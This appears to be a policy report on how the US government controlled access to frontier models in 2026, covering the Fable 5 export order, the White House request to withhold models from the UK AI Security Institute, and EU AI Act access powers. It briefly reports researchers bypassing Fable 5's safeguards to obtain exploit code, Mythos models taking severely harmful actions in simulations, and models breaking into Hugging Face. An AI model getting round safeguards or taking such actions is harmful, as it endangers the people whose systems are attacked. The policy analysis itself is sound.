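An export licence requirement is legally binding, and a company that ignores one risks criminal penalties. The Commerce Department can impose one without first holding a hearing by sending the company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. In June Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order.

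Classification goes further, because passing classified information to someone without the right clearance can be a crime. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Officials could classify the government's own test results in a day. A model that a company trained with its own money is harder to classify unless the company has given the government some control over it, for example in a contract. Congress could change this by passing a law for AI like the one that has long treated nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

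The strongest tool is a national security project, meaning frontier AI development that the host government runs, directs or classifies. Companies might join willingly in return for money, computing power and protection from spies, but forcing them would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A forced takeover would therefore probably need a new law, and even a willing merger would take months.

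### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

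Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the treasury secretary, and within about 24 hours Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

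Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could also write the exploit code. If that is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

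The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that the bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. That is a good reason to suspend access for a few days but a weaker one to suspend it for 18, especially when rival models with the same abilities stayed on sale.

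On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned for users around the world the next day, but Mythos 5 at first stayed limited to the approved American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its other partners, including foreign ones, but it was still "coordinating" with the government about them.

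In his letter withdrawing the requirement, Lutnick reserved Commerce's right to impose it again "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on standards for future releases. Anthropic also promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for joint research. The host state therefore came out of the dispute with better access than before, while Anthropic made no similar promise to any ally.

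The shutdown angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that they should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right, since the order also cut off Americans and applied to one company, with which the administration was already in a bitter dispute. But allies deciding how much to rely on American models have to plan for losing access, whatever the motive. Britain had tested Fable 5 before its release, yet the order treated British officials like any other foreign nationals.

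### Choosing who gets new models

On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic had chosen its own Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak, but both companies' partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

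Spencer Fane reported that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers after a government request. Mythos 5 was also still limited to selected American organisations.

These limits did not yet apply to foreign testers. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 despite the restriction. The British government could therefore examine a model that British banks and power companies could not use. This helped Britain learn about the danger, but British companies still had to defend their systems without the model.

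### Mythos 5.1 and the request to withhold models from AISI

AISI lost this privilege with the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to a set of American organisations in early September without first giving it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

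AISI could still use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks much of the sensitive hacking and biology work that Mythos will do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI could not check this improvement before the release, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards.

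The reason for the decision became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official, who said that the developers were "American companies" and that the administration had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

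The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The claim that this had always been the policy is doubtful, because AISI worked on Fable 5 before its release in June, in the same weeks as the US government. The official may have meant only that the Americans had to finish first.

It is also uncertain whether the request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. News of that decision came about two weeks before Politico's report, so either the request predated the report or Anthropic acted for other reasons. One possible reason is AISI's testing accident in July, which mostly involved Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the accident. But Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the government to expand access, which suggests that the government had a say.

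The request had no legal force, but Anthropic received it soon after the June order. Commerce could impose another licence requirement if it thought the company had broken its commitments, whose exact terms are secret. Anthropic therefore had little to gain from refusing. OpenAI had less history of conflict with the administration, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position on unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

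AISI's loss of access is usually counted as 17 days, from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. The loss was longer for Mythos 5.1, with 32 days between Kelly's article of 9 September and the reported reversal. New versions of leading models were arriving every few months, so a delay that long could cover much of the time a model was still the best available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
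| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the administration is choosing who gets new models |
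| Early September | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from AISI |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal |

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June order rested on the idea that Anthropic exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. No court has decided whether that is correct. If it is wrong, Commerce cannot lawfully use a licence requirement to stop AISI from testing an American model over the internet.

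American export law covers sending or taking an item out of the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country, so an American company that shows secret chip designs to a French engineer in California may have exported them to France.

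Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model fits neither category well. A user sends a prompt to the company's servers and gets back an answer, but never receives the model's weights, design or source code, and the model does not move. In 2016 Commerce explained that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

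The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another one. A foreign company could acquire some of the model's abilities that way without seeing its weights. Anthropic would find this hard to deny, because it has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release. It compares the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code that programmers write, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

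This argument is strong for deemed exports but protects users abroad less. The exclusion applies to foreigners inside the United States, but sending object code overseas can still be an export. The government would have to argue that the model's answers amount to the model itself or contain controlled information of their own.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has proposed the second argument, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled item might itself be controlled "technology". The company clearly does release its answers to users. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. However, Lutnick's letter did not name any dangerous answers or controlled items they might help to build. It applied to the two models as a whole, including their use for poetry or tax advice.

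The letter had other legal problems. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered every foreign national. It did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 made possible. It also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June four members of Congress, two Republicans and two Democrats, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had met the legal requirements for consultation and public notice when using that power.

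Other laws might not have helped. The government could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for them. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services under sanctions law, as it has for Russia, but that law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. It also provides nothing as quick as an "is informed" letter.

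A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once the models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore make the same claim again, and another short shutdown could end before a judge rules on it.

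The legal risk for foreign testers probably rises with the depth of their access. A British official who queries a hosted model is in much the same position as a paying customer. Documents about how the safeguards work look more like technology, and a copy of the weights almost certainly counts as technology. Commerce could therefore most easily forbid the access from which AISI would learn the most about a model.

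### What the October reversal left open

AISI's access seems to have resumed. Its monitoring results of 2 December covered a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. It is unclear whether AISI received the model at the same time as the American agencies or had to wait for them to finish.

It is also unclear whether the White House did more than withdraw its request. If it didn't, it can make another at any time. A written exemption for AISI would help Britain more, but neither government has published one. The reports mention no other country's institute, so Japan or France may have gained nothing from Narayan's lobbying.

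The answer may be in the unpublished testing framework, which Conner was still asking about two days after The Telegraph's report. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court in September for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

If the framework tells developers to give the United States the first look at every covered model, the October decision might be a standing exception for Britain, or it might apply only to models below the secret hacking threshold. In the second case, AISI would not get early access to the models it most wants to see. A foreign government cannot tell from news reports which is true, and even a developer that knows may be required to keep quiet.

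Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop other kinds of work, such as setting standards for private testing companies. This is a sensible precaution, but Britain could not use that work to find out what an unreleased American model can do.

### Absorption into a national security project

After a request or an export order, the developer is still a private company that wants foreign customers and can lobby to get them back. A national security project would change that. There is no public sign that the American government has decided to start one, but the security argument for closer government control is getting stronger. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. In November, *Eight Ways the President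 Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

The government could improve security without creating a single project or ending foreign testing. It could protect several companies' weights and still let AISI query their models. But the more of the work it classified, the less the companies could decide for themselves.

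#### Why voluntary foreign testing would end

Today a developer can give AISI access to a model because the developer owns it. Once the model is classified, the developer needs the government's permission to share it. Under American rules, a person may see classified information only if an official has cleared them, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need to know" it for authorised government work. A British tester would normally get access only through an agreement between the two governments. AISI would then need permission from the government it hoped to check.

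Clearances would also change who works on the models. The United States grants them only to its own citizens, with limited exceptions. Many AI researchers are foreign, so a secret project would have to exclude some of them or make special arrangements. Excluding them would leave fewer people inside who might object if the project served only the American government, and fewer who could explain its work to an ally.

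Military control might end pre-deployment testing by foreign institutes, because that testing depends on a commercial launch, which gives the developer a deadline and a reason to want outside approval. A military project could use each model as soon as it was ready and never sell it. It might sell a weaker version to the public, which AISI could test, but AISI would not know how much weaker that version was than the secret one.

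American officials could still invite a few cleared allies to see the models. They might share more than a company would, since they could include classified test results and military uses. But they would decide what to show, and they would be most likely to stop sharing when relations were bad or they had something to hide. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to conceal violations of the law, but a foreign government that had never seen the information would find it very hard to use that rule.

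#### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have examined whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, they conclude that the answer is very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good.

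The clearest benefit of a single project is less competition between Western companies. A company that fears losing to a rival may skip safety work to release its model sooner, and a single project has no Western rival. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams within the project could compete and governments could regulate several companies instead. Competition also does some good by giving companies a reason to look for flaws in each other's models and to publish safety research to improve their reputations.

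A single project might also be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would be a more valuable target and so attract more determined attacks, perhaps before the defences were ready. Tom and Rose see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

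Many supporters of a single project want it as a way to beat China. Pooling the West's computing power should speed up American development and widen the American lead, which would let the United States slow down later for safety work. But it is uncertain whether the lead would grow, because China might respond by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal the model. A large official project could also be slow and bureaucratic.

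The case against a single project is mainly about power. If every leading Western model belonged to one organisation close to the president, a small group could more easily keep the best version for itself or give it a secret loyalty, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect this. The rest of the world would also have worse access to advanced AI, because customers would have no competitor to turn to if the project refused to sell to them.

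A government could build limits into the project, such as requiring it to sell access through several companies, but Tom and Rose doubt these limits would last. A company with competitors has to sell widely to survive, while a monopoly that sells widely because of a policy can drop the policy. They acknowledge they could be wrong, for instance if only a single project could keep the weights safe from theft.

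The events of June support their concern about access. When Fable 5 went offline, foreigners could still use GPT-5.5 and other American models, and AISI could still work with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If there had been only one project, one letter could have cut off every leading Western model. But competition gives less protection than one might expect from the number of companies. The September request went to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House could easily have asked a third company.

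#### Which earlier commitments might survive

An ally that expects a project of this kind would want commitments before the project starts. The commitments Britain has now would probably not last. The 2024 memorandum between the institutes is probably not binding. A contract between AISI and a developer could be binding, but it could not oblige an American company to break American secrecy law. Britain might at best win compensation, but many contracts excuse a company whose government has forbidden it to perform.

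A formal agreement between governments would be harder to abandon, but in American law a later act of Congress can override an earlier treaty. Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946 despite wartime promises of cooperation. An ally's access would be more secure if it were written into the law that created the project. The president could then end it only by persuading Congress to change the law or by openly ignoring the law, and in either case the ally would at least have some warning. Rasser's proposed review agency, with its path to mutual recognition, could be a starting point if Congress also gave it authority over government models.

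Existing channels for sharing secret intelligence would probably stay open, because their staff already have clearances and the channels do not depend on a commercial release. They would suit a short report on what a new model could do, but they were not built for months of testing by AI specialists, and they would leave out most countries.

The United States could not take back what an ally already had. AISI would keep its test results, its private tasks and the skills of its staff. A government with a copy of a model's weights could keep running the model on its own machines. All of this would lose value as the secret models improved, but an old model could still help to repair software, and AISI could use its past results to estimate what the next model might do. An ally worried about suddenly losing access therefore has a case for asking now for copies and detailed records, even if the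 developer offers only a hosted version and a promise to keep it available.

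## Sovereignty objections and the host state's claim to the first look

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Stan quotes a senior official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". This is a sovereignty claim that the country hosting a frontier developer should decide who examines its models. American officials support it with arguments about voters, national defence, secrets and economic growth.

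### The American case

Unlike foreign governments, the US government answers to American voters. If AISI leaked a dangerous finding about an American model, Americans might suffer the consequences but could not vote a British minister out of office. President Trump made the point bluntly to the United Nations two days before the request became public. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the United States would watch the technology through its own Justice Department.

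The defensive argument is that a model good at finding security flaws can find them in American government networks. The government therefore wants to repair those networks before anyone else learns what the model can do. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that this was the aim of the September request. Executive Order 14409 has a similar purpose and gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of military and civilian government networks.

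Foreign testers might also pass on what they learn, or lose it to spies. The White House order makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Britain is an ally, but it has its own commercial interests. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI. Those companies would benefit from knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

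In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how fears about secrets tend to spread from one group of users to the next. A security official who worries that people will strip the safeguards from a published model may then worry that rivals will copy a model through its public interface, or that a paying customer will bypass its safeguards. A foreign institute that tests models without safeguards would be an obvious next worry.

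Finally, officials do not want to slow the industry. Trump told the United Nations he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". A foreign test could delay a product launch, and its results could give other governments a reason to demand new rules.

### Looking first, choosing who else looks, and looking alone

These arguments are often used to defend three different rights: to look at a model first, to decide who else looks, and to be the only one who looks. The United States could have the first without the second, or the second without the third. For example, it could test every model first and then let developers share it with anyone they liked.

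The American government has openly claimed the right to see new frontier models first. It has also helped choose which companies get them early. It has not claimed a permanent right to exclusive access, but an ally that had to wait indefinitely for American permission would be no better off than if it had claimed that right.

| Argument | Look first | Decide who else looks | Look alone |
|---|---|---|---|
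| The government answers to American voters | Weak support | Yes | No |
| American systems need repairs | Yes, until the repairs are done | No | No |
| Foreign testers may leak secrets | Weak support | Yes | Only if no foreign tester is safe |
| Foreign testing may slow the industry | No | Only for tests that delay a release | No |

The defensive argument is the best one for looking first, but once the government has repaired its systems, it has no defensive reason to keep a trustworthy ally waiting. The argument also fails if the public already has the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the September request to models that the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Withholding a launched model from AISI protects American networks only if AISI would have received a more dangerous version than the public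 did.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to vet testers, since some institutes are more secure than others. A fixed delay would probably do little to reduce that risk, because an institute that would leak a secret on the first day would probably also leak it a month later. The United States already trusts Britain with secret intelligence, so it would be hard to argue that no foreign tester is safe.

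The argument about growth can also be made against the American review. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. Some companies evidently thought the American review would delay them. AISI's testing need not add any delay if it runs alongside that review.

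The American government is accountable to voters, which is a reason for it to set the rules for American companies, including rules on who may receive a dangerous product. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that elected governments, not companies acting alone, should make such decisions. But it also says companies should be free to share models with trusted outside testers "before or alongside" the government's review, so that no single institution becomes the gatekeeper. If nobody else could test the models, voters would have less information to judge their government by.

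"Because they're American companies" explains why the United States has legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how it should use that power. American drug companies submit new medicines to European regulators without waiting for the American regulator to finish. Unlike a new medicine, however, a frontier AI model could be used to break into the Pentagon's computers. The official therefore also needed the defensive argument, and gave it in the same conversation.

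### Secrecy, harm abroad and the choice of inspector

Voters cannot hold a government to account for something it keeps secret. Because the testing framework is unpublished, an American who suspected the review was too lax could not check.

A defender of the government could reasonably reply that voters elect members of Congress to oversee secret programmes for them, as the intelligence committees do with surveillance. But the executive order does not require anyone to report to Congress about the models. Trump seems to see little need for such checks. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard it needed was a "high IQ" president.

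Secrecy weakens the American case, but it does not by itself give Britain a right to test the models. The US government could address the secrecy at home by publishing the framework or briefing Congress on the results.

The case for involving other countries is stronger when a model can harm their people. Developers in many countries use the platform run by Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. A patient in Lyon whose hospital was attacked with an American model would have no vote in an American election. If the American government's authority comes from answering to the people its decisions affect, then affected people abroad have some claim on it too.

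Roytburg reports that more than 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for binding safety measures shortly before Trump's speech, but neither the United States nor China supported the call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more modest request, telling the assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks.

A prompt and honest report on what American models can do would let France protect its hospitals, and the United States could provide one without letting anyone else run the models. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Passing those reports on to the countries affected would be an easy first step. France would need to test the models itself only if it had reason to doubt what the United States told it.

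It would have such a reason if it suspected the American government of misusing the models. A government under suspicion should not choose its own inspector, just as a company accused of fraud should not choose who examines its accounts. This is an objection to letting the United States decide who else looks, but the United States could still look first as long as the inspector later gets the same model. Given the choice, Washington would probably pick an ally that was unlikely to make trouble, and Britain's refusal to criticise the boat strikes in public might count in its favour.

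In the RUSI article, Hurel objects, as Liu does, to the hidden criteria for choosing partners, though she does not deny that governments have a legitimate interest in seeing models. She adds that those left out have no way to appeal. She argues that "trusted partner" is a political label that does not specify what the partner may do with the model. She contrasts this with the EU, whose powers to examine models are set out in published law.

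Hurel also warns that shutting other countries out may backfire. They could invest in their own models or rely more on Chinese ones, as Singapore has done by building its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. The United States would then be protecting its right to examine models that fewer foreigners used, and it would know less about the models they used instead.

### Foreign overseers have interests too

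AISI has no duty to protect Americans, and the British government has its own regulatory aims. Burnham is trying to make Britain a world leader in AI regulation, and the September request seriously set back that effort, according to a Telegraph story summarised in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Butcher reported that the British government was already preparing to call for international regulation when the White House restored access in October. An American official could reasonably suspect that AISI would publish whichever findings helped that campaign.

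Sharing information with a foreign government risks foreign capture, in which oversight of one country's industry comes to serve another country's interests. This can include withholding findings. Suppose Britain's AISI discovered that American agencies were using a model to spy on American protesters. The British government might keep quiet in return for a better trade deal, and the protesters could not vote against it. Or suppose AISI found a flaw in software that both countries used. British intelligence might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than report it, and the NSA would be tempted to do the same.

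Hurel worries that, without a common standard for access, each American company has to bargain with Washington alone, and that a company in a weak position may let the government shape its products. British officials can therefore object to American influence over the models, much as American officials can object to British influence over AISI's findings.

The risk of foreign capture is a strong reason not to let AISI block an American release or write American rules, but a weaker reason to stop it from testing. If AISI shows how to get past a model's safeguards, the developer can repeat the attack and see whether it works, whatever the British government's motives. If AISI kept quiet about a flaw, that would be harder to correct, though a second foreign tester with different interests might report it.

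Overseers who owed the protesters a duty, such as congressional investigators or judges, would still serve them better, unless the president had prevented those overseers from doing their jobs.

### A first look with a deadline

One possible compromise would give the United States 30 days alone with each new model, after which a fixed list of allied institutes would automatically receive the same version. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model publicly without penalty if CAISI failed to finish its evaluation by a legal deadline. A rule for allies could likewise let the developer share the model with them once the American deadline had passed, without asking again.

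Hurel asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable", and the bargaining over the draft order suggests the latter. The length of the wait matters a good deal to an ally. Mythos 5.1 came about three months after Mythos 5, so a 30-day wait would have taken up about a third of that time, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken up nearly all of it.

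The compromise could also accidentally end British pre-deployment testing. If a developer released its model on the thirty-first day, AISI would get it at the same time as everyone else. Giving AISI another 30 days before the release would solve this but annoy the developer. Overlapping the two reviews would be better. The Americans could have the model to themselves for 14 days and share it with AISI for the remaining 16, so the developer would wait no longer than it does for a full American review.

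Two weeks or even 30 days may be too short to repair every important American system, since a small hospital can take months to install a patch. The government would want to extend the deadline in emergencies, but an unlimited power to do so would let the United States remain the only government with the information for as long as it liked. The agreement could allow one extension of, say, 15 days, and only if the government told its allies that a serious flaw remained unrepaired.

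Publishing a patch can also put allies in danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. The United States should therefore warn its allies about flaws in shared software before the patches come out, even if it is not yet ready to share the model that found the flaws.

A deadline does little to prevent leaks. Hurel recommends long-established computer security principles, such as giving testers only the access they need for their work and ending it after a set time. These limits would protect the weights and most trade secrets, but a tester could still tell others how to bypass the safeguards.

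Under the compromise, a government that American voters elect would still get the first look. If Congress wrote the rule into law, voters could also read it. The president would lose the power to choose among allies for each new model, which is the part of the present system closest to choosing one's own inspector. But the United States would still have to agree to the original list, so it could leave out a government it expected to be difficult.

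The allies would still have to accept some danger. A government that wanted to use a new model to hack an ally could do a lot of damage in 14 or 30 days. The delay would matter less for domestic surveillance, which might go on for years, but the ally would still be testing the commercial model rather than the version American agencies used.

The release to allies would also be automatic only if the developer already had any export permission it needed. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could stop it with another letter. A determined president could still break the agreement, but a fixed date would make the breach obvious. Under the current arrangement, an institute that has not received a model may not know whether the developer is running late or the White House has intervened. If a deadline passed without delivery, the institute would know that something had gone wrong and could demand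 an explanation.

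## The European Union's legal power to demand information

AISI can test an American model only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to give the European Commission information and, on demand, access to their models. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Its AI Office has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it has far less practice than AISI.

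### What developers must do without being asked

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a European Commission explainer describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that today's frontier models far exceed. The Commission's examples, quoted in Fortune (2026), include biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and "threats to fundamental rights". Mass surveillance of a government's opponents would threaten fundamental rights, so the European list comes closer to covering misuse by the host state than the American hacking benchmark does.

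Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act's formal name, adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
- assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling and using it
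- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

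Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each new covered model's abilities, risks and safeguards around when it puts the model on the European market. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

However, the developer writes the report. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The timing is also worse than Britain's, because AISI may have had access to a model for weeks by the time the AI Office receives the report.

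### From a request for documents to a recall

If the routine documents are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying (European Commission, *Article 91*). The AI Office can begin with informal talks. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

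Article 92 lets the Commission examine the model itself if it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows it to demand access to the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

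The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a host state could ask the developer which weaknesses the Europeans had been looking for.

This legal access is deeper than any AISI has described receiving from a company, but the AI Office may struggle to use it. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its powers began, according to Agence Europe, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could count against many of the people who know these models best.

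Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The grounds for a fine are breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. The developer first gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

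The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models, and the Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 91.

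### What the AI Office may pass on

Article 78 obliges the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. A developer can therefore answer more frankly than if rivals might read its answers. But this duty also leaves the AI Office less free than AISI to publish its findings, and secret findings do little to restrain a host government.

The article lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an arrangement to protect it. The AI Office could then warn Britain or Japan about an American model that their own institutes had not received. The Act does not require such sharing, so an ally would still depend on the Commission's goodwill.

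### Models outside the EU market

The EU has power over American developers because they want European customers. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. It therefore might not cover a model that no European can use.

When only American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, it was probably not on the EU market. But Fable 5, which Anthropic offered in Europe, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Since the Act regulates models and not only the products built on them, the AI Office could have demanded access to the model behind Fable 5 with the safeguards off. That would have shown it most of what Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic might have objected that the two were separate models, and no court has ruled on the question.

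The Act is harder to apply to models that a company keeps for itself, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns developers not to assume that such models fall outside the law. The Act's introductory text counts a model as on the market if the developer builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The text makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU.

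A research model that never leaves a company's laboratory would probably qualify for that exception. A version made only for the American government, such as Claude Gov, would probably also be outside the EU's power to demand information. The EU therefore has the least power over the models a host government would be most likely to misuse.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

The EU's first prominent attempt to gain access to a restricted American model began before the AI Office could compel companies to cooperate. In May 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had proactively offered access to its new model, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not reached that stage, according to the broadcaster KFGO. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.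 Regnier responded by warning that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

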